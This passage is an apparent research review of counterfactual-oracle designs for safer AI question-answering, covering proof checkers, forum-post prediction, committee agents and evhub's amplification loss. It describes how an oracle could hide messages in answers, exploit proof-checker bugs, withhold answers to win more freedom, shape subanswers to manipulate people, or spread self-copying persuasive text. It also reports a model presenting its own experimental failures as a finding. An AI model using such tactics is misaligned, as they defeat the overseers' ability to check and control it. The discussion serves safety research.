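Several proofs can also share the shortest length. One commenter suggested putting all the possibilities in a fixed order and requiring the oracle to use the first whenever it has a choice. If the oracle must also give the shortest proof, this would leave exactly one acceptable answer, but the checker would again need evidence that nothing earlier in the order qualifies. The commenter doubted that any ordering could exclude every hidden message, but hoped at least to make messages too convoluted for a human to extract, though another AI system might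 still be able to extract them.

Even a unique answer can be harmful. A commenter pointed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a mathematical result under which proofs can be read as programs. For some theorems, every proof might amount to a dangerous program. Restricting the oracle's choice of answer would not help, because the danger would come from the question.

### Gurkenglas's certificate

Gurkenglas also proposed a more general limit, which allows the oracle some choice but measures how much. It works as follows.

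1. People define L, the set of acceptable answers, and a default probability μ(x) for every string x. Shorter strings get more probability, and strings of the same length get equal shares.
2. The oracle writes a program that produces answers at random, with probabilities P(x).
3. It proves to a simple, trusted checker that the program only produces answers in L, and that P(x) ≤ c · μ(x)/μ(L) for each of them.
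4. If the checker accepts the proof, people run the program once and read the result.

Here μ(L) is the total default probability of the acceptable answers, and c is a constant that people choose. Suppose L contains 1,024 answers with equal default probabilities. With c = 1, the program must choose among all of them evenly, so the oracle can only decide whether people get an answer at all. With c = 2, the oracle can restrict the program to any 512 of them. Each further doubling of c halves the number of answers the oracle must include and gives it one more bit of choice, until at c = 1,024 it can pick any single answer.

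The limit also caps the risk of a harmful answer. If harmful answers make up a fraction h of the default probability in L, the program produces one with probability at most c · h. For example, if h is one in a million and c is 8, the probability is at most eight in a million.

Under this rule, padding an answer requires a much larger c. Suppose L contains a particular proof and every string that starts with it, and the total default probability of the strings at each length halves with each extra bit, split evenly among them. The proof alone has half the total probability of L, so c = 2 is enough for the oracle to submit just the proof. To add a 20-bit message of its choice, it would need c = 2⁴¹, or about two trillion.

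With a small c, the oracle has to know how to produce a wide range of acceptable answers to give even one. People might therefore start with a small c and raise it until they get an answer. Gurkenglas warned that this would be disastrous if the oracle cooperated with itself across episodes, because it could keep refusing to answer until they had given it all the freedom it wanted.

The method also assumes that a typical answer in L is safe. Gurkenglas wrote that this might fail for programs that predict a sequence well, since careful human work might arrive at a safe program but a random choice might not. And people have to define L mathematically, which they can do for "proofs of this theorem" but not for "good advice".

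### Bugs in the checker

All these proposals rely on a checker that rejects false proofs. Giammona worried that an oracle would exploit bugs in the software, and suggested using several checkers or picking one at random. If one of three checkers has a bug and the checker is picked at random, a false proof that exploits the bug passes a third of the time, so an oracle with no true proof would still gain by submitting it. Requiring all three to accept the proof is safer, but the oracle then has to write it in three formal languages.

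Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses, but he saw no sign of this happening. By 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

Training could give a model a motive to cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, consistently produces models that cheat. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but according to the post, it is unclear whether people found all of them on purpose or models found some while trying to earn reward. The writer's colleague considers Lean a harder target.

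Erasure would make such cheating harder to notice, because nobody reads the answers that earn the reward. One precaution is to ask for something that should be impossible. The entry with the infinite penalty includes such a request, for a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard rules for whole numbers, is inconsistent. If a checker accepted one, a bug would be a much more likely explanation than a real inconsistency.

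A sound kernel also does not guarantee that the formal theorem matches what people meant. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that Lean had no clear notion of "correctness" for adversarial situations such as an AI proof. People who question an oracle should therefore write the formal statement themselves and ask the oracle only for the proof.

### Computer-checked proofs in late 2026

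The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize problems that Giammona had in mind. AI has now proved it and several other famous conjectures. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a much stricter check than a journal would normally demand.

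OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges it takes to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts the result without having looked at the proof, because it has a Lean certificate. A reader who relies only on the certificate learns only whether the result is correct, so a message hidden in the proof could not reach them.

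None of these systems is a counterfactual oracle, because no random draw hides their answers, and people read and publish them. Their success shows that questions with a reliable checker can yield major results, but it does not show whether erasure makes an AI system safer.

Giammona also worried that people would not be able to understand the proofs, and that worry was justified. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work through the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems verifies solutions automatically and does not measure whether anyone can read them.

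People can rewrite a proof once they understand it. Rewriting would remove most messages hidden in the wording or order of the steps, although the researchers have to read the original first. Aaronson also reports a new method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network. Its main ideas came from an AI system, and three researchers then checked and simplified them.

A correct answer may still have little practical use. The smallest shape in OpenAI's disproof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI system that Huiberts consulted. Huiberts adds that the software that people use for such problems does not work the way the conjecture assumes.

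AI systems have made much less progress on work that no program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A program can check a paper's proof but not whether its question is interesting. None of the machine-checked entries is among the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, where Armstrong preferred questions that predict difficult human work.

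## Questions about what people would have written or decided

Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for questions that ask the oracle to predict work people would otherwise do themselves. Once people have written their own essay on AI safety, a program can measure how close the oracle's hidden version came to it, even though no program can check whether such an essay is right.

### Predicting a forum's best posts

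The main entry in the *Contest* thread concerns the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish work on making AI systems do what people intend. Readers' votes on a post add up to a score called karma. Wei Dai left the question's period and number of posts open. With a month and five posts, it works as follows.

1. People ask the oracle to predict the five best posts of the coming month.
2. If there is no erasure, they read the predicted posts at once and build on them.
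3. If there is an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual, without having seen the prediction.
4. At the end of the month, a program finds the five real posts with the most karma. It uses a machine learning model to measure how similar the predicted posts are to them, and rewards the oracle accordingly.

The commitment is easy to keep because researchers would write the posts anyway. The scoring date needs more care. If posts are scored at the end of the month, a post from the last day will have had only one day to collect votes, so the oracle would do best by predicting posts from early in the month. Scoring a few weeks later would avoid this.

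Karma also measures what readers like. If next month's most popular post will contain a mistake that few readers notice, the oracle's best answer contains the mistake too.

Wei Dai thought the question safe because people would see only posts similar to those they would have written. A commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate readers. Wei Dai suggested predicting a more secure forum in that case, such as a private one inside a research team.

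### Commissioned work, votes and messages to the past

A second entry, "Plagiarize the future", extends the idea to any publication, including newspapers, journals and blogs. Wei Dai listed disaster warnings, research in any field and making money as possible uses.

People can also commission the text used to score the oracle. The entry about a book on life extension failed because it based the reward on sales, which a hidden answer can't affect. The entry would work if the scorer compared the oracle's text with the finished book. Another commenter suggested the same method to a newcomer who wanted to know how important coffee is to the US economy. People would ask the oracle for an essay. After an erasure, they would pay an expert to write the best essay possible and score the oracle's essay by its similarity to the expert's.

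In the entry about a citizens' assembly, the oracle would predict a count of votes, so scoring it doesn't require a similarity measure. The oracle would lose some reward for every vote it got wrong. The entrant's example was the Irish assembly of 99 citizens that considered abortion. The entrant hoped to learn what a society would decide if its members had enough time and expert advice, but thought the question was better suited to testing an oracle than to making laws.

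cousin_it's question lets the future choose the subject. The user promises that, after an erasure, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they could have sent to themselves a week earlier. The oracle predicts that message. It could contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or lottery numbers, and the user doesn't have to know in advance what to ask about.

This promise is harder to keep than the others because, after an erasure, the user has to work on a message that comes too late to help anyone. If they would hurriedly write two lines, the oracle's prediction will be just as short.

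The oracle also can't supply information it has no way to predict, such as lottery results. If the user would include the winning numbers in the message, the predicted message will probably include numbers too. For a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, they will almost certainly be wrong, because there are about 14 million possible results. A reader couldn't tell from the message that these numbers are less reliable than the parts the oracle could predict well. cousin_it also pointed out that a hostile AI might come to write such messages.

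### Saving time, up to a human ceiling

These questions mainly save time and labour. Suppose an expert takes a month to write an essay and charges $10,000. If the erasure probability is 1/100, people pay for one essay for every 99 they read, or about $101 per essay read, and they get those 99 immediately.

The commenter who suggested the essay on coffee admitted that this method "only gives you human levels of performance". An oracle far more capable than the expert still gets the highest reward by predicting what the expert would write. If it predicts that the expert would overlook an important statistic, it should leave the statistic out.

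People have to do the work only after an erasure, which is rare, so they can promise more of it. For example, they could commission essays from ten experts and have a panel choose the best. This would cost $100,000 after an erasure, but would average about $1,010 for each essay they read. Wei Dai's forum question gets a similar benefit for free, because it asks only for the best few of many posts.

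Giving the experts more time would also improve the essay, but it lengthens the horizon, so adding more experts is usually better. One entrant proposed asking the oracle what the entrant would conclude about a problem after a decade of thought. After an erasure, the entrant would have to spend ten years on the problem before the scorer could score the oracle's answer.

Researchers can also repeat the question, as in "Debate prep", so that each set of predicted posts builds on the sets they have read. They have an 89% chance of getting through twelve rounds without an erasure. Each answer goes about a month beyond what the researchers already know, so twelve answers might contain a year's progress.

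Mistakes would carry over from round to round, and experiments would be a particular problem. If a real post would report an experiment's result, the oracle has to predict it. A wrong guess would look just like a finding, and researchers might build on it for several rounds before anyone ran the experiment.

### How the similarity measure shapes the answer

Suppose two posts are equally likely to come top. Post A argues that a new safety method works, and post B argues that it fails. The program compares texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content are close together. Suppose A and B are 2 units apart, and the oracle could also write a blend halfway between them.

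| Scoring rule | Average score for predicting A | Average score for the blend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance | −2 | −1 | The blend |
| Minus the distance | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 1 if the distance is under 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A (or B) |

Squared error works for a share price because the average of two possible prices is meaningful. The average of A and B is a post that nobody would write, and readers might mistake it for a balanced assessment. The third rule produces a realistic post but doesn't warn readers that the opposite conclusion was just as likely. It also gives a learning system no credit for getting closer until its answer is within 0.5.

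Counting shared words has a different flaw, which is that pasting two possible posts together can score better than predicting either one. One common measure, the F1 score, combines the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the real text with the fraction of the real text's words that appear in the answer. Suppose posts A and B are equally likely to come top, and each has 1,000 words, none of them shared. Predicting A scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Pasting both posts together scores 2/3 whichever comes top, because the answer contains every word of the real post and half of the answer's words are right. A limit of 1,000 words would remove the advantage of pasting.

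People can avoid these problems by asking for probabilities instead of a single text. The oracle assigns a probability to each possible post, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real one. This is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. People then draw one post at random according to those probabilities, and get A half the time and B half the time. Language models already assign probabilities to texts, a word or part of a word at a time. One contest entry asked for a probability distribution over messages, though its purpose was to limit the harm from dangerous ones.

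Wei Dai warned that a learned similarity measure might not be secure, in which case the oracle could write text that exploits it. For example, if the measure rated some odd string of characters as close to every post, the oracle could get excellent scores on its erased answers by writing that string, even though the answers would be worthless.

People would also see the string when they read the answers, so they would notice the problem. They might not notice an ordinary-looking post with a few phrases chosen to raise its score. Wei Dai's fallback was a simpler measure. Word counts are crude, but people can work out in advance which answers would score well, as with the two pasted posts.

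### The committee that becomes an agent

Wei Dai's entry "Superintelligent Agents" uses the oracle to predict decisions instead of texts. A system asks the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then follows the predicted recommendation, which may be to ask the oracle another question. For a company whose product may be faulty, the process might go like this.

1. The oracle predicts that the committee would ask what would happen if the company recalled the product. The system puts that question to the oracle, which predicts the consequences.
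2. The system does the same for two other options, sending customers a warning and doing nothing.
3. The system asks what the committee would recommend if it knew all three predictions. The oracle answers that it would send the warning, and the system sends it.

If an erasure happens on a question about the committee's choice, the real members read the relevant earlier answers and decide. If it happens on a question about the consequences of an action, the company has to take that action, as it promised.

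Although each answer is only a prediction, the whole chain is an agent because it considers options, compares their consequences and acts. It can also work much faster than a committee. If the erasure probability is 1/100, the real members would have to make only about ten decisions in a chain of 1,000.

Wei Dai compared the result to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better options a person might choose instead of searching for the best one. The comparison fits because the options come from predictions of what the committee would suggest. The committee could also break hard questions into parts and put those to the oracle.

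The human ceiling limits the committee's suggestions and judgement, but the committee can base them on forecasts that no person could make. Another of Wei Dai's entries, "Hacking/phishing assistant", divides the work in the same way, with people writing the candidate messages and the oracle predicting how the target would respond. Wei Dai thought this safer than training an AI by trial and error, because people would avoid messages that might, for instance, cause psychological damage. After an erasure, however, someone has to send the message to a real target.

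Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If the committee would have a 1% chance of rejecting each predicted decision, a chain of 50 has a 39% chance of containing at least one it would reject. The committee reviews only the decisions that follow an erasure, so it would miss most of these errors.

Wei Dai considered cousin_it's question about as general as the committee question. The message to the past could recommend an action, and the committee could recommend showing the operator a message. But a person reads cousin_it's message before anything happens, while the committee's recommendation can be carried out directly.

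### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Wei Dai acknowledged that the forum question was close to earlier ideas and asked Armstrong whether this counted against it. One of those ideas comes from Paul Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, which considers systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Whenever such a system needs a decision, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system consults a person; otherwise, it predicts what the person would have told it and uses that prediction.

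At that rate, a person who reviews five decisions a day can oversee about 500,000. The reviewer can spend hours on each one, even if the machine had to act within seconds. Christiano noted that with so much time to answer, a group, or even a whole democracy, could replace the person.

The probability of consultation stays above zero because the people need some practice and the system needs examples to learn from. Christiano thought a sophisticated AI would need few examples. For example, if it has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can expect that person to object to a plan that involves dropping the boxes.

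Christiano also argued that the predictions never have to be superhuman, so good enough predictors will exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level. With a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake the person would also have made. A weak predictor makes more errors, but the system "won't fail by virtue of having different preferences" from the person's.

Wei Dai later questioned whether approximate predictions are that harmless. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists "safe approximation" among the problems counterfactual oracles leave unsolved. An oracle that can't predict people exactly might predict something like a person with non-human values. Whether this happens depends on the pattern of the errors. Random errors partly cancel out over many decisions. But if an oracle slightly underestimates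 how much a committee cares about privacy every time, 1,000 decisions will add up to a policy the committee would not have chosen. People can check for this in the erased cases, where they have both the prediction and the real decision.

### Supervised learning by a longer route

During the contest, Wei Dai began to doubt whether these questions needed an oracle. Supervised learning trains a model to match correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to earn rewards. Having an oracle predict human work looked to Dai like building supervised learning on top of reinforcement learning because supervised learning seemed less prone to manipulation. Dai asked whether it would ever make sense to do this instead of using supervised learning directly.

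Wei Dai's post of 10 September 2019 treats the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning in which the system never stops learning. It describes Christiano's counterfactual oversight as the same scheme applied to imitating people.

Christiano had reached a similar view in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He wrote that the scheme, though it looks strange, is close to how people already train systems when they keep collecting labelled examples after release. He expected it to be more than most projects need, and valued it mainly as reassurance that a robust and fairly efficient method exists for extreme cases.

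Wei Dai's doubt seems justified for the forum question, because a model can learn most of what it needs from existing posts. The erasures add a continuing check on the answers people use, and this check matters more as the forum's topics move away from those in the old posts.

### Asking a language model for the post

In July 2020, a forum user asked what could go wrong if people gave Wei Dai's task to a future language model that wrote at least as well as a team of experts. The suggested prompt was the opening of a series about the most promising ways to audit what goes on inside complex models. When one person tried the prompt on a model of the time, the model wrote a fluent introduction that defined artificial intelligence but never described a way to audit anything.

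Some people who replied worried that a very capable model might slant its arguments to serve a hidden goal. Another concern was that researchers might pursue poor ideas because the model wrote about them convincingly. An oracle rewarded for writing text that resembles popular posts could mislead researchers in the same way.

A language model continues a text in the way its training data makes likely, so a prompt that begins "A post from 2050" may produce science fiction. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because its scorer compares its answer with what researchers really write during the period, and fiction would score badly.

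### Evidence on predicting research results

An oracle that predicts research papers has to predict which ideas work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this, using pairs of ideas from conference papers. The two ideas in each pair were methods with the same aim, and the model had to predict which did better on most of the benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did little better than chance.

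They also gave 45 pairs about language processing to human experts. The majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%), which could easily be luck. But testing one of those ideas took an average of 103 hours of expert work, so even a modest ability to predict results would be valuable.

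*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards to train much smaller models. Leaderboards also suit counterfactual oracles, because a program can read the results from them.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict how much a proposed change would improve an AI system, rather than which option would win, using the records of 2,653 real experiments. The researchers compared the predicted ranking of the changes with the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The average score across five research settings was 0.506 when the models were given no past results, and 0.774 when they were given results from earlier experiments in the same setting.

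Past results helped more than a better model did. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest model with past results (0.638) scored higher than the strongest model without them (0.621). Results from other settings also helped, though less. This suggests that people who ask an oracle to predict research should give it detailed records of earlier experiments, including the failures that rarely appear in forum posts.

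Wang and colleagues ask for the median improvement, meaning the middle result if researchers ran the same experiment many times. The median can hide a serious risk. If a change helps slightly in 60% of runs and ruins the system in the other 40%, the median is a slight improvement. Someone who can run the experiment only once would also want to know the chance of failure.

### Evidence on producing research

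Models are better at predicting results than at producing whole pieces of research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work.

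The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. A post based on that experiment might look convincing, and a program that measured similarity could not detect the mistake.

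In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the October results, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgement, which make up most of the work of writing a good research post.

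Other users are more impressed. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. Mollick also had it do original academic research, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called interesting and useful. That research is one user's demonstration, while Epoch graded every model against the same requirements.

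Epoch's results suggest that an accurate prediction of an employee's report would be better than what the models write themselves, even though it could be no better than the employee's own work. But Epoch asked the models to do the work, not to predict what an employee would hand in. To test Wei Dai's idea more directly, Epoch could ask employees to complete a random sample of the tasks without seeing the models' predictions, then score each prediction against the employee's report.

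## Splitting a hard question into subquestions that can be checked

An oracle that predicts an expert's essay can do no better than the expert. People might get further by splitting a hard question into parts, asking oracles about each part and combining the answers. Each part may also be easier to check than the whole. Combining answers is risky, though, because the oracle designs protect people only if each answer is rewarded separately.

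### Two halves of one answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider people who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit answer. These people could use two low-bandwidth oracles. The first would pick one of 32 groups of 32 answers, and the second would pick one answer from that group.

A list L may contain only safe answers while L × L, the list of all pairs of those answers, contains some harmful ones. For example, five bits are enough to specify a letter of the alphabet, and a single letter can't persuade anyone of anything, but two letters can spell "go".

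Whether the oracles can exploit this depends on when the first one gets its reward. If people can check the first half by itself, they run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before asking the second. The first oracle then does best by giving the correct half, because nothing later can add to its reward. The second oracle can choose only among 32 endings to the first oracle's half.

If people can check only the complete answer, they can't reward either oracle until they have read all 10 bits. The two oracles can then aim for any of the 1,024 possible pairs of answers. If one pair would lead people to release the oracles, each oracle gains by supplying its half.

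In Wei Dai's "Bug Finder" entry in the *Contest* thread, a low-bandwidth oracle names a place in a program and a type of bug, experts search there, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find. Whether people can split this question and check each part depends on whether the bug has noticeable effects. Suppose the program has 32 files with 32 functions each. If it keeps crashing, people can ask which file has the bug, check the answer by swapping in an older version of that file to see whether the crashes stop, and then ask which function. If nobody has noticed anything wrong, the only way to confirm the file is to find the bug, so the file and function have to be checked together.

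### Chains of short answers

sandfort's chain, in which counterfactual oracles take turns to add advice on making a better processor until an erasure occurs, avoids this problem because people settle each reward before the next oracle starts. sandfort argued that the finished series would be much safer than an equally long answer from a single oracle.

The chain can miss design improvements that depend on first making a change for the worse. After an erasure, people build a processor from the advice so far, so each oracle does best by choosing the piece of advice that would help most if no more followed. Suppose better cooling makes the processor 1% worse by itself, but allows a faster clock that would make it 20% better. No oracle will suggest the cooling while any harmless alternative remains on the list, so the chain never reaches the faster clock.

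People can also ask separately how reliable an answer is. In another of sandfort's entries, a second counterfactual oracle predicts the score that the first would get, and people discard the first answer if the predicted score is too far below the maximum. A single random draw determines whether both answers are erased, because the first answer gets a score only when it is erased. Suppose a share price will be 40 or 60 with equal probability. Under squared error, the first oracle answers 50 and the second predicts a score of −100, so people who had set their limit at −25 would discard the forecast.

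### evhub's entry

The entry by evhub combines a counterfactual oracle with iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano and colleagues described in 2018. The method trains a model to match the answers of a person who can ask it subquestions. Suppose the model can at first answer only one-step questions. A person can combine several of its answers to answer a two-step question. Once the model has learned to match this person, it can answer two-step questions directly, and the person can use it to answer harder ones. The answers the model is trained to match therefore improve as the model does.

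In evhub's version, people put a question to the oracle as usual. After an erasure, a person answers the same question without seeing the oracle's answer, but may ask the oracle other questions. The loss is

L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q)).

- Q is the question.
- M is the oracle, and M(Q) is its hidden answer.
- H(Q|M) is the answer the person writes when they can ask M anything except Q.
- d is an automatic measure of the distance between two written answers, which might be a language model.

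Suppose a town asks how long it would take for 400 new street lamps to pay for themselves. The oracle answers "four years", and the draw erases this answer. A clerk then gets the question and asks the oracle two subquestions. The oracle replies that the lamps would cost $120,000 and save $40,000 of electricity a year. The clerk divides the cost by the yearly saving and writes "three years". If d is the difference between the two answers in years, the loss is 1. After enough cases like this, the oracle should be able to give the clerk's answer without the intermediate steps.

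Each of the clerk's two questions has its own erasure draw. If the draw erases the oracle's answer about electricity, another person works it out, asking the oracle smaller questions such as the price of a unit of power. The clerk uses that person's figure, and the scorer compares it with the oracle's hidden answer.

The rule against asking Q itself also needs to cover close variants of Q. If the clerk asked "In what year will the lamps have paid for themselves?" and copied the reply, the oracle could answer both questions with any date and still have a loss of zero.

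evhub thought that this loss had a good chance of rewarding the right behaviour, but that nothing guaranteed that training would produce an oracle that actually tried to minimise it.

### Could the oracle shape its subanswers?

Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to consult the oracle after an erasure. The oracle might shape a subanswer to make the main answer easier to predict. For example, it could tell the clerk that nobody can estimate the savings, so that the clerk writes "impossible to say", as the oracle had predicted.

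An oracle that cared about its total reward and could recognise a subquestion would have a strong motive to do this. The scorer is certain to score the main answer, because the draw has already erased it. With ε at 1/100, the subanswer has only a 1% chance of being scored and a 99% chance of reaching the clerk.

Christiano replied that the reward for each answer depends only on its own question, so other questions asked in the meantime should make no difference. People could even think of the questions as going to different oracles. An oracle that optimized for reward on more than the current question would be a problem in any design, because it could use its first answer to get an easier second question.

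Wei Dai accepted much of this but still thought nested questions were riskier than questions asked one after another. One concern was "simulation warfare", in which an AI simulates many copies of another AI and rewards those that comply, so the real AI complies in case it is one of the copies. A higher oracle might use this to control the oracles answering its subquestions. Christiano pointed out that if this were possible, an oracle could also do it to the oracles that ran before it.

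The other concern was an oracle whose objective is to do well on a fixed range of possible questions, whichever it receives. Manipulation can change which question people ask next in a sequence, but not how well the oracle would answer any particular one. With nested questions, however, a subanswer can make the main question itself easier to predict. This argument assumed that every question came with a full record of the earlier ones, and Wei Dai later conceded that an escaped oracle could supply a false record.

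Christiano called this line of argument "a doomed game" and wanted to reason about which models training would select. The default he imagined was to collect records of the erased cases and choose the candidate model that predicts them best. Every candidate is scored on the same records, which people gathered while some earlier model was answering. A candidate can get credit for accuracy, but not for influencing the clerk, because it was not running at the time.

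For this reason, Christiano doubted that erasures were needed. He acknowledged that ordinary training on all the data would converge on self-confirming predictions, but asked why that was bad. One answer is the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, since publishing a 90% chance of a run can make a run that likely. His argument works better as a reply to Wei Dai, because it shows that training need not reward a model for shaping its subanswers. Wei Dai objected that real training also uses techniques that help models generalise to new cases, but Christiano did not think this made a difference.

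### Erasing the whole tree

evhub then suggested giving a reward only if every subquestion was erased too. Nobody would read any of the oracle's answers, so it could not gain by shaping them. The drawback was that the oracle would hardly ever receive a reward. evhub thought this acceptable only if people could specify the oracle's goal directly, without needing many scored cases to train it.

Wei Dai replied that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions themselves. If each question splits into five and there are six levels of subquestions, the tree has

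1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 answers.

The chance of success is also negligible if each question has its own draw. With ε at 1/100, the probability of even six erasures in a row, one at each level, is 10⁻¹², and this tree needs 19,531 erasures.

A single draw for the whole tree would fix the problem with the odds, but people would still have to write every answer in the tree. At ten minutes an answer, that would take about 3,255 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work. A rich organisation could afford that occasionally. With four more levels, the tree would have over 12 million answers and take one person about a thousand years of full-time work.

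Under evhub's original rule, people do very little work. Each of an erased question's five subquestions has only a 1% chance of erasure, so each erased question leads to about 1.05 human answers on average. The workload is this small because the clerk reads the oracle's subanswers, which is what worried Wei Dai.

To approximate the fully erased case, evhub proposed raising the erasure probability with each subquestion. But once that probability passes 1 in 5, each erased question leads to more than one other erased question on average, and the work grows with every level. The other proposal was to make the reward grow exponentially with the depth of the erasure. Along a single line of subquestions with ε at 1/100, the reward would have to grow more than a hundredfold at each level for the deepest erasure to dominate. After six levels, the reward would be more than a trillion times its original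 size, and the oracle would almost never receive it.

Wei Dai saw no point in approximating a case in which people would run out of resources, because if they have to do all the work anyway, the oracle could predict what some people would write after thinking normally for a while. evhub agreed that this was a good point.

### A loss that adds up to zero

evhub's next proposal returned to the original rule. If each run of the oracle cared only about its own reward, the motive for shaping subanswers might disappear. But different runs might still cooperate without communicating, each expecting the others to reason as it does, and make people easier to predict across the whole tree. To prevent this, evhub subtracted the average loss on the other questions:

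L = d(H(Q|M′), M(Q)) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ d(H(Q′|M′), M′(Q′)).

M′ is a copy of the oracle, n is the number of erased questions in the tree, and the sum covers every erased question Q′ except Q. Suppose three questions are erased and the distances are 1, 2 and 6. The losses are −3, −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to zero. If the runs cooperated to halve every distance, the losses would be −1.5, −0.75 and 2.25, which also add up to zero, so the runs would gain nothing as a group.

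evhub was unsure that this would work when only the erased questions count. In fact, the formula usually can't be applied. If the main question is erased and the clerk asks five subquestions with ε at 1/100, there is a 95% chance that none of the five is erased. Then n is 1, and the formula divides by zero.

evhub also identified a deeper problem. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts the model in whichever direction reduces the loss. The subtracted term does not depend on M(Q), so it has no effect on that direction, and training would produce the same model with or without it. According to evhub, this shows that gradient descent does not distinguish a model that cares about one episode from a model that cares about many. The proposal could work only if people could build an oracle that really pursued the loss they wrote down.

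Wei Dai thought this deserved separate investigation. Supporters of iterated amplification intended the overseer at each stage to look inside the model and penalise unwanted goals. Wei Dai doubted this could work at the early stages, when overseers have little help.

Another reader asked whether using a different oracle for each subquestion would help. evhub answered that it would depend on the oracles' goals. An oracle that valued its copies' rewards as much as its own would look almost the same in tests as one that valued only its own.

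### A text that copies itself up the tree

Another commenter described how an oracle could get a perfect score on most questions without answering any of them. Let T be a text that persuades whoever reads it to write out T as their own answer. The oracle answers every question with T. After an erasure, the clerk asks a subquestion, reads T and writes T. The hidden answer is also T, so the loss is d(T, T) = 0. The trick fails only at the bottom of the tree, where people answer without consulting the oracle.

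Christiano's first reply does not rule this out. Even if each run optimizes only for its own question, T is the best answer as long as the other runs also give T. Erasing the main answer does not help either, because the clerk still reads the subanswers.

The training method could prevent it, though. Suppose the oracle starts out giving sensible answers, and each training step moves its answer closer to what the clerk wrote. The clerk has never seen T and does not write it, so no step moves the oracle towards T. But a search that tries out complete oracles, letting each one answer the clerk's subquestions, would give an excellent score to an oracle that always answers T. This supports Christiano's view that the training method matters more than the reward formula. It also suggests that evhub's scheme is safest when people update the oracle from the clerk's answers and never choose between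 oracles by how well each one predicts the clerk it advised.

### Experiments on splitting questions

Researchers have since tested splitting questions without using erasures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the aim as having people check subtasks that are easy to judge, then using their verdicts to help judge a main task that is harder to assess.

In 2021 Wu and colleagues applied the idea to summarising books, which *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes as an early success. By 2023 several groups were studying prompts that make a language model split a problem before solving it. Least-to-most prompting asks the model for a series of subproblems, while Self-Ask has it find intermediate facts, such as a person's age, before it answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 that splitting a question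 can make a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answer.

Such prompts no longer improve the results of strong models. *Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, on three sets of competition mathematics problems, running each method 20 times per problem. The model scored 58.6%, 52.6% and 69.8% when it solved the problems directly, and 55.2%, 49.3% and 64.2% with least-to-most prompting. Models of this kind already reason at length before answering, so an instruction to split the problem may add little.

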